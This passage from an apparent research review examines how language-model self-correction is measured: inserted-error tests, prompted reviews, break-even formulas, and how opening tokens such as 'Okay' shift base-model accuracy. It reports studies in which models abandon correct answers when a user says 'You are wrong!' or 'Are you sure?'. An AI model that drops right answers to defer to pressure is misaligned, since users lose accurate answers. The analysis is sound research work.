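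Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning mode on or off, using the same parameters. After internal errors, it answered correctly 4.5% of the time with the mode off, 79.3% with the mode off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with the mode on.

If Tsui's explanation is right, a model's measured self-correction could fall when a developer fine-tunes it on polished answers and rise again during RL, without much change in its ability. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned and final models would then credit RL with an ability that the base model already had.

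### Collecting a model's own errors

Tsui also tested three small models on their own mistakes, and describes a problem with this design. The mistakes came from answers that were still wrong when the model finished writing, so its correction rate in the internal condition is zero by construction. The formula would then give a blind spot of 100% to any model that fixed even one of these mistakes in the external condition.

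Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and fixes 40 of them before it finishes. A researcher who collects only wrong final answers will find only the other 60 and calculate a correction rate of 0%, when the true rate is 40%. Chen and colleagues selected their problems in a similar way, keeping only those where the model had just failed to correct the false claim unprompted. They therefore warn that their results do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

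When Tsui presented the models' own mistakes as the user's (the external condition), the models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B reached it for 9.9% of its own errors in mathematics, compared with 65.2% of the errors inserted into GSM8K solutions. Many of its own errors came from olympiad-level problems, but excluding those raised the rate to only 12.4%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of who made the error, because a model's own errors come only from problems it failed, which are usually harder. Some of the successes may also be lucky second attempts. But the result on inserted errors would have predicted very poorly how the model handled its own, even with both kinds of error in the same position.

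### One model, very different recovery rates

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, by Silver, Sun and colleagues, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. They had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, changed a number, an operation or a phrase so that the solution would lead to a wrong answer. The original model then continued the solution without any hint that something was wrong.

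With an inserted error, Llama 3.3 70B answered 43.1% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 96.4% without one. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 89.3%, but Command R7B, the smallest model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Silver and colleagues conclude that models may correct themselves more than the literature suggests. In most of the more pessimistic studies they cite, models had to criticise a finished answer in a separate step.

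Silver and colleagues also had every model continue from an opening written by Llama 3.1 405B. This made little difference to most models, but QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, scored 66.4% when continuing its own opening and only 24.0% when continuing Llama's. A test that gives every model the same flawed text can therefore underestimate a model that reasons in an unusual style. In both versions Llama wrote the error, which they acknowledge may have made it artificially easy to notice.

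Jia and Mu found far higher recovery rates. The table compares results on GSM8K problems.

| Study and model | What the model was given | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Correction Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | A flawed solution as its own reply | 1.9% |
| Self-Correction Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | The same solution in the user's message | 65.2% |
| Jia and Mu, Llama-3.1-8B | Its own correct solution, cut off after one altered step | 87.6% |
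| Silver and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | Its own first 100 tokens, altered by another model | 12.1% |
| Jia and Mu, Gemma 2 9B | Its own correct solution, cut off after one altered step | 96.1% |

When an error was placed in its own reply, Llama-3.1-8B recovered 2% of the time in one study and 88% in another. Jia and Mu tested only questions the model could already answer, which explains some of the difference but can't explain most of it. The kind of error probably matters more. Tsui and Silver's team each used a language model to write mistakes that would lead to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu changed a single number or operation, and in most of Gemma's GSM8K cases they changed the operation.

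A wrong operation may have little effect on the answer if the model has already identified the right calculation. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find two people's combined weight, and the altered text has "125 pounds − 498 pounds". Gemma 2 27B continued with "= 623 pounds", which is the correct sum.

Reasoning models usually recover from errors of this general kind. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 600 olympiad problems. They inserted a faulty step, a false fact or irrelevant text at five points in the model's own reasoning, then sampled eight continuations. In nearly all cases, most of the eight were correct. Adding "Wait" after a faulty step raised the share of such cases by less than one percentage point, since there was almost no room for improvement.

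After a faulty step, eight of the nine models wrote between 9% and 32% more reasoning than they had originally, so a tight token budget could turn some of these recoveries into failures. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so their results show that these models can return to a solution they are able to find, but not how well they recover on problems they tend to get wrong.

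In Jia and Mu's experiments with Gemma, errors inserted early in a solution led to more wrong answers than errors inserted late. The share of wrong answers was 33.5% when the altered step came a quarter of the way through and 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. After a late inserted error, the model can still use the many correct steps before it. A model that makes its own mistake early doesn't have this help later in the solution, because everything it has written since depends on the mistake.

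### Bypass, correction and propagation

Most of these scores count correct final answers, but a model can reach one without correcting anything. Silver and colleagues give one example with a correction and one without. In the first, the altered text gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal pay, and Llama 3.3 70B continued, "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate". In the second, the altered text gave a carton of ice cream 20 servings instead of the 15 in the question, and Nemo 12B divided by 15 without comment.

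Silver and colleagues distinguish explicit corrections from implicit ones. Jia and Mu count only the explicit kind as self-correction and call the implicit kind bypass. Their third category is error propagation, in which the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a similar test with only two outcomes, propagation and correction, so it has no category for bypass.

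Across three tests and 21,238 continuations, Jia and Mu classified 45% of Gemma's responses as bypass, 27% as self-correction and 28% as propagation. The proportions varied widely between the tests.

| Test | Accuracy without an inserted error | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

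The 27% is too high. Two people reread a sample of 500 continuations and reclassified 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections as bypass. The language model that did the original labelling was told to count a correction whenever the continuation used the right value, even if it never mentioned the error. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so one can't scale the 27% down by the same proportion.

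Even the count of propagated errors contains mistakes, because the program that extracted answers on BIG-Bench Hard sometimes misread a correct one. In a random sample of 25 cases from that test, people found propagation in 6, while the original labels had 11.

Propagation depended mainly on how hard the problem was for the model. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, it ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, and whether the error was in a number or in words accounted for 0.8%. The size of a numerical error also hardly mattered, in contrast to Yee and colleagues' results for other models. Adding 1 to a number was about as harmful as more than doubling it.

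Success through bypass is a poor predictor of performance on harder problems, because bypass works only when the model can manage without the damaged step. Two models could both score 95% on easy problems, one by detecting errors and the other by ignoring its written steps, but their scores might differ greatly on problems too hard to solve without those steps. Transcripts can't fully distinguish detection from bypass, because a model may detect an error without writing anything about it.

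### When to use inserted errors

Inserted errors work best in comparisons that change one thing at a time. Because the mistake is the same in both conditions, Tsui could show that "Wait" makes models more likely to fix it, and Chen and colleagues could show that models are more willing to reject a claim that comes from someone else. Inserted errors also realistically test some practical situations in which mistakes from elsewhere enter a model's reasoning. Jia and Mu mention false outputs from software tools, misleading documents and faulty work by other AI agents.

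Tests that use inserted errors are much less suitable for estimating how often a model fixes its own mistakes. Tsui notes that the 64.5% blind spot results from the controlled design and shouldn't be expected in ordinary use. Artificial errors and problems the model has already solved can make recovery look easier than it is, while a prefilled reply that already looks complete can make it look rarer. Because the bias can go either way, no fixed adjustment will convert a score on inserted errors into a score on natural ones.

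*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a better design for testing whether models correct their own errors. It starts with 131 competition problems that each of five models had answered both rightly and wrongly in 32 attempts, so every model could solve them. The researchers took one wrong answer from each model, cut it off at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 32 new continuations from each point. These continuations can reach the right answer, so the design does not force the correction rate to be zero.

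The cuts come at fixed percentages, however, so the first few may come before the model has made any mistake. Researchers could instead find the first wrong step and cut just after it, as Wu and colleagues did. They could also include solutions that went wrong but ended with the right answer. Comparing the continuations with new attempts started just before the mistake would show how much harm the mistake does once the model has written it down.

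## Asking a model to review its answer: repairs and new mistakes

The tests in the last two sections measure corrections within a single reply. In another common design, the model gives a complete answer, the experimenter asks it to check that answer, and the model answers again. This works with closed models that don't allow prefilling. It also includes answers that were right the first time, so researchers can count how many the model replaces with wrong ones after the review.

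### The 2023 result

By 2023, several studies had reported that language models improve their answers when asked to review them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this still happens without outside feedback. The researchers asked a model for an answer, told it to review the answer and find problems, then asked for an improved one. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each.

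| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Up to two reviews, stopping at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column follows the procedure of two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion. After each answer, a program checked the answer key and ended the process if the answer was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and each request for another review meant that its last answer was wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, picking an untried option at random at each review would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, an increase equal to most of the reported gain.

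Without the answer key, the models often changed correct answers to wrong ones. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it replied that it had made a mistake. It kept the correct daily cost of $2.50 but multiplied it by 15 instead of 30, and answered $37.50.

That request implies that there is a problem to find, and a more neutral one reduced accuracy less. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after the same request, but to 43.5% after a request to report any serious problems.

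They found two other faults in earlier positive results. One was unequal computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The other was an incomplete first prompt. In a writing task, the model had to use every word on a list, but only the review prompt made this clear. When the first prompt included the complete instruction, GPT-3.5 initially used 81.8% of the words, and a review lowered this to 75.1%.

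Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on up to three sets of questions. Accuracy fell after a review in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but in only 19 of 54 cases across GSM8K and a test of causal reasoning. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore too sweeping for later models. But neither a rise nor a fall in accuracy proves whether a model is good at correcting itself.

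### Why the change in accuracy is a poor measure

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separately measure the chance that a right answer is still right after the review, which they call the confidence level (CL), and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, which they call the critique score (CS).

Suppose a test has N questions and the accuracy of the first answers is Acc1. Then N × Acc1 answers start out right, and a share CL of them stay right. The other N × (1 − Acc1) start out wrong, and a share CS of them become right. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the accuracy after the review:

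Acc2 = Acc1 × CL + (1 − Acc1) × CS

With Acc1 = 0.80, CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20, a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100. On review, it keeps 76 of them and changes 4 to wrong answers. It also corrects 4 of the 20 answers that were wrong at first, so its accuracy stays at 0.80.

A review breaks even when it spoils as many answers as it repairs, that is, when Acc1 × (1 − CL) = (1 − Acc1) × CS. Solving for CS gives the break-even value:

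CS = Acc1 × (1 − CL) / (1 − Acc1)

This value rises with starting accuracy because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. CL is 0.95 throughout the table.

| Starting accuracy | CS needed to break even | Change in accuracy if CS is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.03 | +10 points |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | +5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | −2.5 points |
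| 0.95 | 0.95 | −3.75 points |

Above a starting accuracy of about 0.952, the review lowers accuracy even if the model repairs every error. If the rows were successive checkpoints of one model, its chances of keeping a right answer and of fixing a wrong one would be the same at every checkpoint, but a researcher who plotted only the change in accuracy would conclude that self-correction helped at first, then had no effect, then became harmful.

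The formula also explains why the answer key made such a difference in the early studies, since stopping at a right answer sets CL to 1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if CL and CS stay constant, repeated reviews bring accuracy closer to CS / (1 − CL + CS), whatever the starting accuracy. In the worked example this limit is 0.80, so ten reviews are no better than none. With CL = 1 and the same CS, accuracy would be 0.84 after one review and 0.98 after ten.

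The next table gives measured values for GSM8K from Yang and colleagues, with the break-even value of CS calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CL | CS | Break-even CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 19% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 48.1% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 47% |
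| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 2% |

GPT-4 Turbo fixed three times as large a share of its errors as Qwen2.5-72B did, but its accuracy fell while Qwen's rose slightly, because Qwen almost never changed a right answer. Yang and colleagues also propose a single score that adjusts for starting accuracy. The score is 0.5 whenever accuracy stays the same, so the model in the worked example gets the same score as one that never changes an answer.

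CS also counts lucky second attempts as repairs. In these experiments, the request for a review only repeated the question. Suppose a model ignores its earlier answer and starts again, with a 90% chance of success on half the questions and 50% on the other half. Its accuracy is 70% both times, but it has a CS of 57% and a CL of 76% without reviewing anything. The change in accuracy is useful here because starting again under the same conditions can't raise average accuracy, so a real gain must have another cause.

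A higher score after review need not come from better reasoning. The largest GSM8K gain that Zhang highlights is Llama-3.1-8B's, from 17.4% to 43.0%. The model repaired 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones. But its starting score is suspiciously low, since the older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% in the table above. Qwen2.5-7B likewise starts at 21.7% in Zhang's data but at 91.9% in Yang and colleagues'. Prompts, answer formats or token limits probably account for much of these differences, so many of Llama's repairs may be answers that it merely finished or formatted properly the second time.

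Zhang documents similar problems in two other runs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus used up its budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens on 650 of 1,319 first attempts. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after the review, with no repairs and no new mistakes. But in 432 cases the program had kept the first answer by default, without an explicit decision from the model.

### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

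A model may fail to repair an answer because it doesn't detect the error, can't locate it, or can't do the step correctly. It may also report an error where there is none. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, reviews made 342 answers worse and improved 233 across five models. In 69.6% of the cases where the answer got worse, the main cause was that the model criticised a correct solution for an error that wasn't there.

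*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tests the three abilities separately, using 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model first solved the problems. For each one it got wrong, it then judged whether its solution was correct, tried to correct it without help, and tried again with a hint about which step was wrong.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 500 problems | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
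| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognized as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected without a hint | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected with a hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

The study's main result is that the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which it calls the "accuracy-correction paradox." Its error depth hypothesis is that stronger models make errors that are harder to correct. In support, it reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while 77% of DeepSeek's were logic errors or misreadings of the problem.

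This evidence is weak. DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors (16.7%). If its true rate were 28%, the combined rate of the other two models, it would still correct five or fewer about 12% of the time. The models also classified their own errors, and a classification is hard to trust from a model that recognized only a tenth of its errors. Claude corrected slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did, although a smaller share of Claude's errors (37%) were calculation slips.

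Another, simpler explanation is that each model had a different set of errors to correct. Suppose GPT-3.5 failed all 30 problems that DeepSeek failed, and each model corrected five of them. If GPT-3.5 also corrected 40 of its other 138 errors, its total would be 45 out of 168, or the reported 26.8%. The two models would then be equally good at correcting the problems they both failed, and the paradox would come entirely from the easier problems that only GPT-3.5 got wrong.

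Mistakes in the answer key, which a model can't fix by reviewing its answer, would have a similar effect. If the key were wrong for 10 of the 500 problems, and both models were marked wrong on all of them, those 10 would make up a third of DeepSeek's errors but only 6% of GPT-3.5's.

The plainer reading is consistent with the study's claim that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder, but not with its suggestion that stronger models are worse at correcting errors. Researchers could settle the matter by comparing the models on the problems they all failed, or by asking each model to correct the others' wrong solutions as well as its own.

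The detection test, like the one for the OLMo-2 checkpoints, included no correct solutions, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% may reflect a tendency to label any solution wrong. Claude's results do show that a model can correct an error without detecting it. Claude recognized 15 errors and corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 it hadn't recognized, probably by solving those problems again.

The hints came from the models' own guesses about which step was wrong. The study concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with a hint and five without. The other two corrected fewer errors with hints, which suggests that the hints often pointed to the wrong step but is not evidence that an accurate hint would fail to help. As Zhang notes, Tyen and colleagues had found that models could correct errors when given the location but could not find the errors themselves.

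In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B correctly judged its own flawed reasoning 17.3% of the time and another model's 44.1% of the time. This may be a bias towards its own work, as the study suggests, but here too a model's own errors come from problems that are hard for it, which could also explain the gap.

### Tasks where a review helps

If detection is often the obstacle, reviews should work best where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a long list holds. A solution is hard to find but can be checked just by going through the list.

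They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table shows two of the models, with CL and CS calculated from the published counts of repaired and spoiled answers.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CL | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% |
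| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 39.0% | 42.8% | 92% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20.0% | 37% | 17% |

On SAT, both models corrected most of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku kept only 5 of its 22 right answers. Its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose, and its choices look much like guesses. Judged by accuracy alone, both results would count as successful self-correction.

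Within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the average gain was highest for logic puzzles about who lives in which house (16.2 points) and lowest for movie recommendations (−4.3 points). Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each of the 23 kinds of task on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it required. Gains correlated with both ease of checking (0.65) and reasoning required (0.54).

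Differences between the prompts could explain some of these gains. On the open-ended BIG-Bench questions, the first prompt told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", while the prompt for the revised answer said it could think step by step. The improvement may therefore come from letting the model reason at greater length rather than from the review. Huang and colleagues had found a similar fault in earlier work. On SAT, only the review prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one. A fair control would give the first attempt the same instructions and number of tokens.

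The critic prompt for BIG-Bench told the model not to assume that the answer was right or wrong, and to write "No errors found" if it found none. In the word games, however, the prompt presented the first answer as another player's suggestion, which might make a model more likely to reject it. In a version of Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell, while Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4% of its clues and its score rose.

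### Ability and obedience

Asking for a review also suggests that the answer may be wrong, and a model trained to please its users may change its answer for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama3-8B on GSM8K. When they replaced the repeated question with "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again", CS rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%, while CL fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, accuracy after the review would drop from 78% to 69%, even though the model became slightly more likely to fix an error.

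Zhang found the same pattern when 11 models reviewed their BoolQ answers under five prompts, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. As the prompts pushed harder for change, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least.

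Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. They then tested two replies to the same first answers, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!", whether or not the answers were right.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": spoiled | "Are you sure?": repaired | "You are wrong!": spoiled | "You are wrong!": repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
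| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude made almost the same number of repairs after either reply, so its ability to fix these errors seems not to have changed. But the share of right answers it kept fell from 93% to 29%, and its final score fell from 132 to 49. That drop measures deference to the user rather than skill at correction. GPT-5.2 gave up more right answers after the milder reply, so you can't predict how a model will respond from how forceful the challenge sounds.

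*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer under pressure, without new information, from correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Self-correction differs from both because the model must correct a wrong answer without new evidence. A repair after "You are wrong!" is weak evidence of this ability, since the user has already told the model that its answer is wrong.

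To test whether a model detects its errors or changes answers simply because it was asked to review them, researchers could compare how often it changes wrong answers with how often it changes right ones. CS can't show this difference because it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another.

A model's tendency to defer to criticism can also change during training. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares a neutral request for review with a message that the answer was wrong, using the same first answers to chemistry questions. After the neutral request, a model changed 3% to 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, depending on the stage of training. After being told it was wrong, it changed 22% to 32% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers. Compared with the neutral request, the negative message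 made the model about five times as likely to abandon a right answer at the first stage and about nine times as likely at the third. A researcher who used only the negative message could mistake this growing deference for a loss of the ability to self-correct.

A base model asked to review its answer may not do so, and would then score badly even if it could detect errors well. If reviews start to help only after a model is trained to follow instructions, the training may have taught it to respond to the request rather than to correct mistakes.

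## How prompts and opening words change the measured ability

A base model given a mathematics problem does not always try to solve it. It may write a bare number, restate the problem or add more instructions, since any of these could come next in a document. The first few words of the reply largely determine which it does. A model may therefore score low only because it tends to open with words that don't lead to a solution, and a different prompt or first word can raise its score without further training.

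### Accuracy as an average over openings

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured this effect in Olmo-3-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. Their main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They divide each reply into an opening c and a continuation y. For a prompt x, the probability of the whole reply is

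p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the model produces this opening, and the second is the probability that it then continues in this way. An ordinary test score is the average of the accuracy after each opening, weighted by how often the model produces that opening.

The prompt ended without a full stop, so most replies began with one. In a sample of 2,000 replies, accuracy depended heavily on the words that followed.

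| How the reply began | Share of replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The accuracy of the whole sample is the weighted average, 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 = 41.5%. After a single line break, the model's most common next words were "Answer", which led to a correct answer 14% of the time, and "Problem", which did so 1% of the time.

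The model might use blank lines mainly on easy problems, which could explain the difference in accuracy in the table. To test this, Wang and colleagues prefilled the same opening for every problem. Accuracy was 76.6% with the full stop and blank line, and 26.2% with the full stop and single line break. Both figures are close to those in the table, so the opening itself must cause most of the difference.

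### Choosing an opening without an answer key

When the model began with a blank line, its next word was nearly always "Okay". Wang and colleagues call such an opening a token cue. They searched for each model's best cue in two steps, without using the correct answers.

First, they ranked openings of up to two tokens by the average probability the model gave them over 100 training problems, and kept the top 20. They then sampled 16 replies to each of 30 training problems with each opening and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is 0 bits if all 16 are the same, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers and 4 bits if they are all different. They chose the opening with the lowest average entropy. The method relies on a model tending to reach the same answer repeatedly when it works a problem out, while its guesses vary more.

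A model's answers could also agree with one another and still be wrong, so the researchers checked the result by scoring 500 openings on MATH-500 with the answer key. The opening chosen for Olmo-3-7B, a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", came within 1.1 points of the best. For the base model Qwen3-14B, the same search produced "Alright" followed by a comma.

The table gives pass@1 scores for each base model without its cue, with its cue, and after RL applied directly to the base model.

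| Model and test | No cue | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

On MATH-500, a two-token cue raised both models' scores as much as RL did. On the harder AIME 2024, the cue gave Olmo only about half of the gain from RL, so RL may have taught it something more. Olmo's GSM8K result is odd, because a model that solves 75% of competition problems should not fail 40% of grade-school ones. The RL version solved 97% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its low score is a poor measure of its arithmetic.

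The search does not always find a cue that helps much. No opening raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 above 2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which usually writes out its solutions anyway, gained only 2 to 3 points. Cues can also lower scores, as when Qwen3-14B's mathematics cue reduced its score on a programming test from 86.3% to 82.6%. Finding a cue that works proves that an ability was latent, but the search can fail even when the ability is present.

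### How RL changes the opening

RL raised the probability of the chosen cue from 14% to 65% in Olmo-3-7B and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities before and after RL, given the same preceding text. The difference was largest at the first two tokens and small after that.

In one experiment, one version of Olmo-3-7B started each reply and another finished it, to test whether the opening accounted for the gain in accuracy from RL. The base version scored 77.7% when it continued openings from the RL version, which scored 75.1% by itself. With openings from the base version, the RL version scored only 43.7%, hardly better than the base version's own 41.7%. The first result is strong evidence that the base model could already write solutions of this quality. The second is harder to interpret because the borrowed opening included everything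 up to the first blank line and two tokens after it. If the base model had begun with a bare answer, the RL version had to continue from that answer.

The cue also makes reflective phrases more common. Without the cue or RL, 48% of Olmo's replies contained a phrase such as "wait", "hmm" or "I made a mistake". Nearly all did with the cue, and 99% did after RL. In Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 1% to 45% with the cue and to 36% with RL. Two prefilled tokens increased the share about as much as RL did, so an increase after RL does not by itself show that RL taught the models to reflect. Wang and colleagues did not check how many of the phrases led to a correction.

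Two controls suggest that the cue's gain doesn't come from longer replies, although Olmo's replies grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average with the cue. Some other openings produced replies twice as long as the cue's but scored lower than no cue. When Wang and colleagues cut every reply off at the same length and marked it again, the cue was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward.

The cue works only near the start of a reply. Accuracy was about 70% when the researchers inserted "Okay" at the beginning of the first or second paragraph, but fell to between 23% and 30% when they inserted it at the beginning of the third to sixth paragraphs. This was below the 38% that the model scored without the cue, probably because the model was already writing another kind of text by then and continued with it.

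### How training data turns a word into a cue

The effect of "Okay" must come from the text the model learned from, because the word contains no advice about mathematics. Olmo 3's mid-training data include many synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other language models, and 83% of these traces begin with "Okay".

To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues ran a shortened mid-training of 10 billion tokens three times from the checkpoint at the end of pre-training. Each run used the same documents in the same order, but they edited the text in two of them. In the first edited run, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the second, they also put "Okay" in front of the questions in a set of short quiz documents. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with each word prefilled after a full stop and blank line.

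| Mid-training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Chicken" in place of "okay" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| The same, with "Okay" before quiz questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

When asked to factor an expression, the model trained on the original text followed "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the edited text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. The model trained on the edited text still used "chicken" to mean the bird in ordinary sentences.

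Each row comes from one training run, and the scores without a cue differ by up to 13 points for reasons the researchers could not establish. But the change for "Chicken" is 35 points, and the effect appeared again when they repeated the first edit over the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training. In that longer run, accuracy with "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model. They found the same pattern in another base model, SmolLM3-3B, even when reasoning traces made up just 0.55% of the training text.

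"Okay" still helped as a cue after it was removed from mid-training, which suggests that the model had learned the association earlier. The cue already helped at the end of pre-training, and mid-training only increased the benefit. A word can also work as a cue even if it opens few traces. "Hmm" opened only 13 of 148,607 traces but worked almost as well as "Okay".

Instructions in the prompt can acquire their effect in the same way, regardless of their meaning. Researchers have told models to "think step by step" since 2022. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, slightly above the 14.9% for "Think step by step" in the same model. Both scores are low, so this is weaker evidence than the "Chicken" result.

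### Reasoning examples inside base models

These experiments complicate any claim that a base model can already reason. Its training text may include thousands of examples of the behaviour a researcher is looking for. Some of the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's data came from QwQ, a reasoning model that had already been trained with RL. If Olmo-3-7B writes "Wait, let me double-check" before any RL of its own, it may have learned to do so from those traces.

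Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a Russian 80-billion-parameter base model, shows how large this part of the training can be. After general pre-training on 17.5 trillion tokens and two stages to extend the model to longer texts, Yandex trained it on 280 billion tokens of reasoning traces and records of AI agents using software tools. The share of 2026 AIME problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 33.3% to 96.7%. Yandex released only the checkpoint from after this stage, which it calls a base model, so outside researchers can't tell from testing it which abilities the model had before.

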